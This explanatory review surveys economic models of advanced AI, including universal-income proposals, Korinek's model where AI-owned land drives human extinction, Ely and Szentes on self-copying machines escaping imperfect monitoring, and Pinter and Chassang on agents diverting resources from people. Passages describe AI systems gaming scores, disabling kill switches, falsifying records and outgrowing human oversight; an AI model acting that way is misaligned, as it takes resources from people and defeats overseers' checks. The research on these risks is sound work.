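### Universal income and universal ownership

If people cannot count on being needed, the form of their claim on the economy matters. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy, in which owners give money away, gives people the least control. Next comes universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. (Universal basic services would provide things like food and housing directly.) With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares in companies and distributes the dividends. Universal basic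 capital gives the shares to people themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them. People have the most control when they own machines with a "kill switch" that lets them shut the machines down, much as workers can withdraw their labour in a strike.

Trammell and Ho don't sort the proposals by premise, but their descriptions make it possible:

| Proposal | What has to remain true for people to be paid |
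|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners keep choosing to give (transfer) |
| Universal basic income or services | The government can tax owners and keeps spending the money on people (enforcement, transfer) |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state keeps its shares, companies honour them and the government pays out the income (ownership, enforcement, transfer) |
| Universal basic capital | People keep their shares and companies honour them (ownership, enforcement) |
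| Universal basic capital with kill switches | People keep their machines and the switches work (ownership, with less need for courts) |

Shares have a practical advantage over taxes because shareholders are entitled to dividends wherever the company moves. Universal basic capital also relies on the transfer premise only once, when the government hands out the shares, which could happen while people still have jobs and the power to strike. A universal income requires the government to keep paying long after people have lost both.

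People who received a cash income could buy shares themselves, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should do it for them. They give three possible reasons. People might save too little or invest badly. Spreading ownership widely might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. A large fund might be able to invest in private companies that small investors cannot. The first reason also supports limits on selling the shares, which resemble Korinek and Stiglitz's ban on selling land to AI systems.

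Kill switches would depend least on the goodwill of governments and owners. But an AI system running the machines might be able to disable the switches, and millions of people who could turn off essential equipment would endanger each other. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the second problem and offer the idea mainly to show how far the principle could be taken.

Most of the prominent proposals from 2026 are for wealth funds. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, the fund could start by paying out 5 percent of its value a year, or just over $1,000 to everyone in the country. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The tax resembles the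 one on existing factories in Korinek and Stiglitz's paper, and would do little harm to future investment only if investors believed it would not be repeated. At the same 5 percent rate, paying each person $20,000 a year would require a fund almost twenty times as large.

President Trump has also considered giving the public a stake in AI companies, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for it. State ownership still needs the transfer premise. Fortune (2026) noted in July that income from the shares the government already holds goes back to the government with no specific use, and that no rule would direct income from AI shares to people who had lost jobs or pay.

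OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it called early and exploratory. The Decoder reported that the fund would give every citizen a stake and invest in both AI companies and the wider economy. Investing in both would protect people better than holding AI shares alone if the profits ended up with landowners or energy companies. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

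Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may support such plans as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that depends on dividends from AI companies would have a reason to protect their profits, even where that conflicted with protecting people.

These plans are also national. Sanders's fund would pay people in the United States, but American AI could replace workers in any country. A worker in Kenya who lost a job to it would have no vote in American elections and no claim on the fund. That worker would depend on foreign altruism or on a Kenyan government that might have little AI capital to tax.

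## Korinek's model: people and AI systems competing for the same resources

The race between people and AI systems in Korinek and Stiglitz's paper comes from a model that Korinek built separately. He set it out in slides for an economics conference in January 2018, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, and revised it that September in a second set, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. The slides state the main results without proofs. Korinek also has a 2017 working paper on the model, which he doesn't include in the selected research on his website. The fullest published account is a few pages in Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter. The model still deserves attention because it derives whether humans survive instead of assuming that they do.

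### People and machines as entities

Conventional economics treats people as agents and machines as objects. People consume goods, supply labour and act on their preferences, while machines absorb investment, supply capital services and do what the technology allows. Korinek describes both as "entities" that absorb resources, supply work, and grow or shrink in number according to how much they absorb. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, but he thinks the economic function is the same.

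One equation covers both kinds of entity:

L′ = G(x) × L

L is the number of people or machines now, x is what each one absorbs, and L′ is the number in the next period. The growth function G rises with x. The subsistence need is the level of x at which G equals one, so that numbers stay constant. For a person, this means food and shelter. For a machine, it is more naturally called upkeep and means electricity, repairs and eventual replacement. The equation applies whether or not machines are conscious or want anything.

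Horses also fit the description, and they are the first example in Korinek's slides for a later seminar, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019). The same slides relabel the US national accounts for 2018, calling consumption (68 percent of GDP) "human absorption" and investment (18 percent) "machine absorption". Investment includes houses, and people own nearly all of what it builds, so the new labels don't show that machines already use resources for their own ends. The labels would matter only if machines began to keep what they earn.

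### The human maximum

In Korinek's simplest version, the economy makes a single good:

Y = T^a × (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−a)

T is a fixed factor such as land or energy, here called land for short. Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. Human and machine work add together, so either can replace the other. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to the owners of T as rent.

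Suppose a is 0.5 and T and Ah are both 1. Output is then the square root of the total amount of work, measured in human workers. A person needs 0.1 units of output per period. A machine's productivity is 40 times its upkeep, so enough machinery to do one person's work needs 1/40, or 0.025, units per period.

With no machines, the population settles at the number whose needs use up all the output:

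√Lh = 0.1 × Lh, so √Lh = 10 and Lh = 100

Output is 10. Each of the 100 people gets 0.05 as a wage and 0.05 as rent, just enough to live on.

Now people can build machines. One more worker would add 0.05 to output, and a machine that does the same work costs only 0.025, so the landowners gain by adding machines. They stop when the extra output has fallen to the cost of upkeep. If E is the total amount of work,

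0.5/√E = 0.025, so √E = 20 and E = 400

Output is therefore 20, of which 10 is rent. People own all the land and also earn a wage of 0.025 each, so their income covers their needs when

10 + 0.025 × Lh = 0.1 × Lh, which gives Lh = 10/0.075, or about 133

Machines do the remaining work, as much as 267 people would do, and use about 6.7 units of output, while people use the other 13.3. Korinek calls this the human maximum because no other arrangement can sustain more people.

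Machines belong in the human maximum only if they are productive enough. Where sh is a person's subsistence need and sm is a machine's upkeep, the condition is

(1 − a) × Am/sm > Ah/sh

Here the left side is 20 and the right side is 10. If a machine's productivity were only 15 times its upkeep, the left side would be 7.5, and the human population would be largest with no machines. The machine would still do more work per unit of upkeep than a person does. But replacing one worker would use 0.067 in resources and add only 0.05 to output, so each machine would leave fewer resources to feed people.

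"Maximum" refers to the number of people, not how well they live. Output has doubled, but everyone still gets 0.1 because population growth has used up the gains. If the population had stayed at 100, each person would get 0.125.

Wages have also halved, from 0.05 to 0.025, and now cover only a quarter of what a person needs, so people survive on rent. Owning the machines as well would make no difference, because a machine earns exactly its upkeep and leaves nothing for an owner. Korinek remarks that one could equally think of the machines as "emancipated but broke". Most of these people therefore stay alive because of the ownership premise, which Restrepo put in a footnote about land.

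### When AI systems own the land

Suppose that AI systems come to own all the land and spend the rent on more machines. People still own their labour and can sell it at the market wage. The economy stops growing when the upkeep of machines uses up all the output:

√E = 0.025 × E, so √E = 40 and E = 1,600

Output is 40, twice its level at the human maximum. The wage is 0.5/40, or 0.0125, an eighth of what a person needs. Even a single remaining worker could not live on it, so the human population falls to zero.

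The path from one economy to the other depends on the growth functions. A simple assumption is that the number of people or machines in each period equals what they absorbed in the period before, divided by what each one needs. If AI systems take over the land in period 0, the economy then develops like this:

| Period | People | Machine work, in human workers | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
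| 0 | 133 | 267 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 33 | 667 | 26 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,033 | 32 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,286 | 36 | 0.014 |
| Long run | 0 | 1,600 | 40 | 0.0125 |

In the model, output rises in every period while people die out, even if nobody attacks them. Korinek said in an interview (Newman 2018, *What if humans are no longer earth's most intelligent beings?*) that this competition for resources would probably arise even with AI systems that respected human life.

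Many other combinations of people and machines can also sustain themselves. Korinek calls the efficient ones the dynamic Malthusian frontier. At every point on it, the needs of people and machines together equal output:

sh·Lh + sm·Lm = Y

In a market economy, the division of the land determines where on the frontier the economy settles.

| Share of land that people own | People | Machine work, in human workers | Output |
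|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 267 | 20 |
| Half | 93 | 872 | 31 |
| One tenth | 22 | 1,443 | 38 |
| None | 0 | 1,600 | 40 |

If people own half the land, the human population is slightly below the 100 it would have been without the machines. To reach 100, people would need to own five ninths of the land. If AI systems own more than four ninths, the population stays below 100, even though output is at least three times as high as it would have been without the machines.

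Korinek lists several ways the economy could move away from the human maximum. AI systems might start out with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already use other people's computing power without paying for it.

### An economy without human buyers

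Korinek calls the belief that demand has to come from humans a fallacy, and the last row of the table is his counterexample. Machines produce 40 units, and their upkeep absorbs all 40. Power stations sell electricity to chip factories, which sell chips to whoever runs the power stations, so every sale has a buyer with an income even though no buyer is human. The example responds to the common objection that such an economy would collapse because nobody could buy what it made. The writer Martin Ford's version is typical. He argues that the people who depend on jobs for their income are the same people who buy the products.

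The objection does hold under some assumptions. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. After full automation, the workers have no income. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 units although its machines could make 10,000. In a numerical version of the argument, the labour share falls from 60 to 5 percent, and GDP falls by 48 percent as income moves from workers, who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, to owners, who spend 20 cents.

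But this version assumes that nobody invests the owners' savings. When Imas allows investment, more than half of output would have to be invested to keep GDP at its old level, which he considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. He also doubts that a collapse will happen, because people keep finding new things to want. At the machine maximum in Korinek's model, maintaining and replacing machines takes all of output. The two models differ over what machines are for. Somebody who builds fishing machines only to sell fish to people will stop building them when people have enough fish, but an AI system that uses its income to run more copies of itself has no such limit.

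The consumer premise holds today because people own nearly everything and spend the income on themselves, but it is not a law of economics. At Edhan and Hellman's point of "breakaway", automation no longer depends on workers' savings, and in Korinek's machine-only economy it no longer depends on their spending either.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a similar drain, in which AI agents absorb a growing part of output and leave less for people while the economy appears to be booming. There, the agents' unchecked mistakes cause a crash that ends the boom. Korinek's version is more troubling in one respect, because the machines work properly and the output is real, so people could not count on a crash to restore their position.

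### The survival proposition

Korinek's main result concerns the long run, in an economy with many goods where machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and the human population both tend to zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People stay at the human maximum, which Korinek glosses as AI systems having no property rights.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make what people consume.
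- Human labour is essential for making something that AI systems cannot do without.

While there are few AI systems, they could plausibly have no use for what people need, because they mostly need things like silicon and people mostly need things like farmland. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that Earth receives from the sun. But if energy use grew by 20 percent a year from that level, it would reach the full amount in about 38 years. The condition also has to hold for every fixed factor that people depend on. AI systems that used no farmland but used up the fresh water would still starve people.

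If AI systems need human labour, rising wages protect people. Suppose every machine needs a part that only people can inspect. As the population falls, inspectors become scarce and their pay rises until it covers the cost of living, and the population stops falling. But this protects only as many people as the work supports, and whoever owns the machines would profit from automating the inspections. With AGI, no human labour is essential, so this protection does not apply.

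*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this kind of dependence in more detail. In its model, AI systems that share software and computing facilities can all fail at once, and people can help to restore them. If the systems cannot recover without people, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to failures. The number of AI systems then falls and they do less harm. Under the model's assumptions, they never drive the human population to zero, even if they help people too little for the human population to grow.

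AI systems' dependence on people stops protecting people once the systems can recover and grow by themselves. As the human population falls, the remaining people can then offer less help, so systems that benefit people gain less of an advantage over those that don't, and the decline can speed up until nobody is left. Lo and Zhao also find that competition can reward AI systems for investing in their own repair, so dependence may protect people only for a while.

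Korinek's first condition is stricter than it needs to be, at least in the one-good example, because people can survive without staying at the human maximum as long as they keep a fixed share of the land. If people own half the land, they number 93. If machines then become ten times as productive, the human wage drops below 0.002, but rents rise so much that the people's half can support about 765 of them, so the population grows even as wages tend to zero.

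This holds with many goods too, if returns are constant and the owners can keep their land. People with half the land could always work it themselves without machines, which would support 50 of them in the example. This is Restrepo's no-AGI zone with enough land to live on. The human population would vanish only if people lost nearly all their land, by selling it or having it taken. Korinek gives reasons to expect this, including the greater patience of AI systems, but his equations take land ownership as given, so they show that losing the land leads to extinction but not that people would lose it.

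### Three policy options

Korinek attributes the danger to the scarcity of resources that nobody can reproduce, and lists three responses. Two of them are the remedies that he and Stiglitz proposed: a regular subsistence income for people and a "human reservation" of property they may not sell. Readers can use the example to compare them.

Suppose that AI systems own all the land and a government wants to keep 100 people alive. Together, these people need 10 units of income. Output would be 30, less than the machine maximum because people use resources that would otherwise maintain machines. Wages would cover 1.7 of the 10 units, and the government would have to supply the other 8.3, or 28 percent of output. If machines became ten times as productive, output would be 390 and the payments would be only 2.5 percent of it. Korinek points out that technology might also reduce the income people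 need. But more expensive food and housing could raise it again.

Reserving five ninths of the land for people would also support 100 of them at first. But after the tenfold improvement in machines, the rent from that land could support about 819 people. A subsistence income would still support only 100 unless the government chose to raise it.

Korinek's remaining option is to steer technological progress. He doesn't explain how in the slides, but in the interview with Newman he gave the example of AI that helps call-centre workers solve problems instead of replacing them. In the model, steering could protect people by keeping their labour essential, but this would be hard to maintain because each firm would still profit from finding a way to do without them. People also have less need of steering if they own the land. In that case, the human maximum rises from 133 to more than 1,000 when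 machines become ten times as productive, so preventing the improvement would leave people worse off. Steering is more useful for protecting people who own no land, or landowners who might lose theirs.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) divides the future into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and governments can rely on taxing what people consume. In the second, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the output and absorb a growing share of it, leaving too little human consumption to tax. This second stage is essentially the 2018 model with a government added. Society then has to decide how much of the AGI systems' capital to "harvest" each year, much as a fishing fleet decides how many fish to leave in the sea.

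The best rate depends on how patient people are. Suppose AGI capital is worth 100 and grows by 20 percent a year. People could take all the growth and receive 20 every year for ever. If they instead took 5 percent of the capital each year, they would start with 5, but the capital would grow by 15 percent a year and the annual harvest would pass 20 after about ten years. People who cared a lot about their descendants would choose a rate closer to the lower one. But waiting is a good plan only if people can still collect the harvest when the AGI systems are four times as wealthy, so the enforcement premise matters more for patient people than for impatient ones.

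*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, uses the two stages but covers only the first, on the grounds that the second occurs "in the most extreme AI forecasts". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about how people might slowly lose influence to AI, cites the version in Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter.

### Human fertility and machine appetites

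The most obvious objection to the model is that people no longer behave as Malthus described. Families in advanced countries have become smaller as incomes have risen, and Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that income per person could rise partly because people chose to limit births. So there is little reason to believe that a human population made rich by machines would grow until everybody was back at subsistence. The 133 people at the human maximum are the most the economy could support, and a real population might well be smaller and richer.

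The extinction result survives this objection, because it needs only half of Malthus's theory. People don't have to multiply when they are rich. They only have to die, or fail to replace themselves, when they cannot afford to live. One of the population rules in Korinek's 2019 slides has exactly this form:

N′ = min(1, x/s) × (1 + n) × N

When income x is at or above the subsistence need s, the population N grows at rate n, regardless of how far income exceeds s. When income is below s, the population shrinks in proportion to the shortfall. With n at zero and a wage of one eighth of subsistence, 100 people become 12.5 after one period and fewer than two after the next. Low fertility is also a risk, but the model leaves it out. People who owned all the land could still choose to have too few children to maintain the population.

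The model's assumption that AI systems spend the rent they receive on more machines is more doubtful. Korinek supports it by citing the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argue that a sufficiently intelligent system will seek resources whatever its final goals are, because resources help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect AI systems to seek some resources, but it doesn't establish that they will seek them without limit or leave nothing for people. An AI system with a modest goal might stop acquiring land once it had enough, and one that cared about people might own all the land and spend the rent on feeding them. With 8.3 units of rent, it could support the same 100 people as the government in the earlier example, and human survival would then depend on the transfer premise.

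Korinek's equations are also the same whether an AI system accumulates for itself or reinvests because its human owner told it to, since it absorbs resources and multiplies in both cases. But when a human owns the system, the rent belongs to a person throughout, and the owner can later stop reinvesting and spend the income. The worst outcome requires AI systems that keep the income and keep using it to expand. Competition could favour such systems even if developers never intend to build them. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have modelled this process.

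## Ely and Szentes: markets that select AI systems which serve themselves

In Korinek's machine-only economy, people die out because AI systems own the land. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, get a similar result in an economy where people own everything. They show that if buyers cannot tell exactly how a machine will behave, the only stable competitive equilibrium leaves people with nothing to consume. (In a competitive equilibrium, supply meets demand in every market and no firm could earn more by acting differently at the going prices.)

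### Machines that make machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good. The electricity supply is fixed, and people own both the electricity and the firms. Each firm uses one unit of hardware, which lasts for one round of production. A machine consists of the hardware and the AI software that runs on it.

People choose how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it, but they cannot change its software. A single number, h, represents the software. A machine first makes h copies of itself, software included, and then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. If h is 1, the machine makes one copy, which replaces it.

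The paper gives no numerical example, but one production function that fits its argument is

Y = 400HE/(100E + H)

where H is the number of machines and E is electricity, with a total supply of 1. A new machine costs one unit of output. The economy then has two possible equilibria when buyers cannot tell machines apart:

| | Efficient | Machine-only |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 300 |
| Output | 200 | 300 |
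| Output that replaces machines | 100 | 300 |
| Consumption | 100 | 0 |
| People's income from electricity | 100 | 0 |

In the efficient equilibrium, each machine makes one copy of itself and one consumption good. Firms break even, and people spend their electricity income on the 100 consumption goods. In the machine-only equilibrium, there are so many machines that each has only enough electricity to replace itself.

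### How a copying error spreads

Suppose an error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if no such mutant can multiply faster than the ordinary machines, which replace themselves one for one.

If buyers cannot tell machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The mutant makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 consumption goods. With machines priced at 1, its owner still earns 2 and has no reason to unplug it. Its descendants multiply by 1.1 each generation, so the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

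The paper does not trace what happens next. If firms keep running every machine and share the electricity equally, the example develops like this:

| Generation | Ordinary machines | Self-promoting machines | Output per machine | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 25 | 99 | 11 | 1.91 | 98 |
| 40 | 99 | 45 | 1.64 | 87 |
| 50 | 99 | 117 | 1.26 | 45 |
| 55 | 99 | 185 | 1.04 | 4 |
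| Long run | 99 | 201 | 1.00 | 0 |

People would notice little for the first 25 generations, but then consumption would collapse. The ordinary machines would survive, but by then they would get only enough electricity to make their own replacements.

The machine-only equilibrium, by contrast, is stable. A mutant that made 0.9 copies would leave 0.1 units for people, but the number of its descendants would fall by a tenth each generation until none were left. A mutant with a higher h would have only enough electricity to make one copy, like every other machine.

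People would do better at first if firms could scrap surplus machines at no cost. If every machine made 1.1 copies, firms would run about 91 machines and people would consume about 90. But firms would scrap machines at random, so a mutant that made 1.2 copies could still spread. Consumption would fall to 34 when machines made two copies each, to 7 at three copies and to zero at four, the most any machine in this example can make. Ely and Szentes also say that free disposal would not change their results qualitatively.

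### How much buyers need to see

If buyers can see every machine's h, all competitive equilibria are efficient, but only some are stable. Suppose nobody will pay for a machine that makes more than one copy. A firm with the 1.1 machine would then pay 1 for electricity and make 0.9 consumption goods and some worthless copies. It would lose 0.1, so it would unplug the machine. But if buyers see the difference and still pay the same for every machine, the 1.1 machine spreads.

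The paper's main theorem covers the cases in between. Before buying a machine, people see a signal of how many copies its parent made, plus a random error of at most a in either direction. Ordinary machines never give a signal above 1 + a, so a higher one gives a mutant away. Even if firms destroy every machine with such a signal, a mutant's descendants multiply in each generation by

h × G(1 + a − h)

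where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The theorem is that however small the errors are, some mutant has a growth factor above one, so the only stable equilibrium is the one with zero consumption.

This is because very small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 and large errors are rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). Halving a machine's deviation then halves its advantage but cuts its risk of detection to a quarter. A machine that makes 1.1 copies is detected half the time, so its growth factor is 0.55 and it dies out. One that makes 1.01 copies is detected 0.5 percent of the time, so its growth factor is about 1.005 and it spreads.

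The theorem does not address how long the takeover takes. With the same kind of error, the fastest-spreading mutants would grow like this:

| Largest error | Copies per machine | Growth per generation | Generations to multiply a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal at all | 2 | 100% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | About 930 |
| 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.005% | About 92,000 |

Making the signal ten times as precise slows the takeover about a hundredfold. If a generation lasted a year, good monitoring could protect people for a very long time. But software that copied itself every hour would go through 930 generations in under six weeks.

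The theorem also depends on the largest errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, monitoring would detect the machine that makes 1.01 copies 5 percent of the time. Its growth factor would be about 0.96, and no other mutant could spread either. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability density of the error is continuous, so that it falls to zero at the limits. That assumption is reasonable for most measurements, but imperfect monitoring can work when it does not hold.

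A simple copying error would also be easier to catch than the model implies, because a firm can check that two pieces of software are identical without understanding either. The model better describes AI systems that train their successors, an example Ely and Szentes also mention. Each generation of those systems is supposed to differ from the last, so a firm cannot rely on checking that nothing has changed.

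### Why an efficient market fails

The first welfare theorem holds that a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Perrier (2026) lists the theorem's conditions in *Post-AGI Economies*. They include complete markets, prices for all the relevant attributes of goods and no unpriced effects on others. In the black-box case, h is a relevant attribute without a price. The firm with the 1.1 machine earns as much as its rivals, and later consumers bear the cost of its extra copies. Firms still maximise profit, but prices no longer steer them away from machines that serve people badly.

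Ownership doesn't help people, because their property becomes worthless. Electricity is as scarce as ever in the machine-only equilibrium, but it can only produce more machines, which nobody wants, so electricity and machines both have a price of zero. The economy's total income, all of which goes to people, is therefore also zero.

Ely and Szentes therefore keep the ownership and enforcement premises but drop the consumer premise, because output stops serving consumers even though they still want it. They also keep the survival premise, though in an odd way, because consumers have no subsistence need and so go on existing with nothing to consume. The result is more worrying than one that requires AI systems to seize property, because it involves no war, theft or direct competition between machines and people.

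But the model also leaves people no way to go back to producing without AI. The paper begins with a "human economy", in which people rather than software divide output between hardware and consumption goods. In the example, that economy would give them the full 100. Once AI arrives, they can no longer run hardware themselves, and they have no labour to fall back on. If some owners kept hardware free of AI software, and kept the electricity to run it, they could go on producing for themselves, much as in Restrepo's no-AGI zone. This would be harder if people had forgotten how to do the work.

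### Cowen's suggestions

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the paper as finally providing a model of some common claims about AI risk. He also suggested three changes that might weaken its conclusion.

The first was to replace constant returns to scale with rising costs, which would limit the number of machines by making it harder for them to keep reproducing. This wouldn't restore consumption by itself. Suppose a new machine costs 1 + H/100 units of output instead of 1. The machine-only economy would then stop growing at 100 machines instead of 300, but the machines would still use all the output. Rising costs would protect people only if they fell more heavily on self-promoting machines than on ordinary ones.

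Cowen's second suggestion was to allow a richer set of contracts between people and machines. As he understood the draft, people who detected a mutant could only destroy it. He thought a better contract should be available if machines are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average reward. For example, a machine could hand over a fixed amount of consumption goods and keep everything else it produced, which would give it a reason to produce efficiently. But machines in the model do not respond to rewards. Each one makes h copies whatever anyone offers, so a contract could affect which machines survive but not how they behave.

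Contracts between people might do more. Buyers in the model see one noisy signal about a machine's parent, but they could keep records of whole families. A family that averaged 1.01 copies would eventually become detectable, because random errors average out over many observations. A seller could also promise refunds if a machine's descendants turned out to be self-promoting. Either approach might restore consumption if people could trust the records, although Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their own records.

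If AI systems do respond to incentives, markets can offer some protection. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that care about their firm's profit but also about a score that their owners don't value, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the intended problem. When agents divert computing power to the score, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. This protection is incomplete, and it depends on workers earning less.

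In Pinter's model, diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of firms' income but does not affect the agents' scores. A high risk makes useful work less attractive to the agents, so the economy can get stuck with high diversion and low consumption. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence, particularly because it comes from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

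Cowen's third suggestion was to consider mutants that reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than people. Such competition might keep the number of machines down, but people would benefit only if the winners left some output for them.

### Later uses and tests

In the September 2025 version of their survey, Hadfield and Koh use the result to show how, when AI agents that shop badly for people are already distorting prices, using AI in production could make matters worse. They call it a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem". They left the passage out of their December revision.

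The closest thing to a test is a simulation in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026). It removes all human control to study whether AI agents can keep each other working for people. The agents, which run on a language model, grow barley or hops and trade to make beer. They then choose how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expanding their farms. Each agent follows a written constitution, which new farms inherit and the language model revises after every round.

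Chassang ran 100 farms for 100 rounds, ten times for each starting constitution:

| Starting rule | Share of beer that people received | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with agents that don't commit to sharing | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse agents that aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 76% |

By the last 20 rounds, people got only about 6 percent under all three rules. The strictest rule preserved sharing longest, but it blocked so many trades that people received hardly more beer in total than under the second rule. A fourth rule did better by having agents share and exclude others only when enough farms followed the same rule.

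The decline is in the direction Ely and Szentes predict, but selection may not be the only cause. The revisions aimed to improve farm performance, so they could have crowded out the sharing rules even if every farm had grown equally fast. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a better way to isolate selection, with a comparison group that loses agents at random instead of through bankruptcy. But its agents answer arithmetic problems and don't divide output between people and expansion, so it doesn't test Ely and Szentes's result.

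Chassang's agents can also read each other's constitutions before they trade, so the rules that slowed the decline relied on the transparency that Ely and Szentes think is unrealistic.

Lo and Zhao are more hopeful about imperfect monitoring. If people give priority to helpful AI systems when restoring systems after a failure, natural selection can favour the helpful ones even if people sometimes misjudge them, as long as people's accuracy stays above a minimum and the systems still need human help. But checking AI systems takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, each person does best by leaving the work to others.

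## Jones, and Growiec and Prettner: models that put a probability on extinction

In Korinek's model, people die out because they cannot afford to live. Other economists instead give extinction a probability. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes that running advanced AI speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and asks how much risk would be worth taking. His model therefore does not assume that humanity survives. It keeps the other premises, because if people do survive, they consume everything that the economy gains.

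### When to switch off the AI

A social planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries an extinction hazard d, the probability that everyone dies that year. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the risk and all the growth arrive at once. Either everyone dies immediately, or everyone enjoys the higher consumption from then on. The planner maximises

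e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the probability of survival. The second is the utility people get from consumption after it has grown for T years from its starting level, c₀, with death counted as zero utility.

The planner runs the AI until the cost of another year equals the benefit:

d × v = g, where v = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

Here u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US policymakers value a typical American life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption.

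Suppose that g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent. The planner then runs the AI until v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility and today's consumption set to 1, v is 6 + ln(c), so it reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4 and consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

Most economists assume that extra consumption loses value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They measure how fast with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher.

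| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 98% |

These figures match Jones's. If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, g/d is 5, below the starting value of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on in any of the three cases. Jones says both hazards are "completely made up".

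### When more consumption stops helping

With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.99 if it grows a hundredfold, but it can never reach 7, so economists call it bounded. Even infinite consumption would raise utility by only a sixth, so a planner would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it immediately.

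Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a planner who used it would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer bounded utility.

But the bound may rise. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, mentions Philip Trammell's objection that new products keep raising the best life money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. If AI raised the bound from 7 to 14, the planner offered infinite consumption would accept a 57 percent chance of extinction instead of 14 percent. Economists can estimate risk aversion from how people behave today, but they have no data on how good life could become with products that do not exist yet.

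### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones has the planner decide once whether to adopt AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With risk aversion of 2 and his other assumptions, total welfare works out as follows:

| | Welfare | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
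|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| AI brings 10 percent growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite consumption | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate | 458 | 29.0% |

The acceptable risk is the one that would bring expected welfare back down to 325. Halving the death rate raises this risk about sixfold, far more than infinite consumption does. The bound on utility limits the gain from extra consumption, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other, apart from discounting. In Jones's words, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

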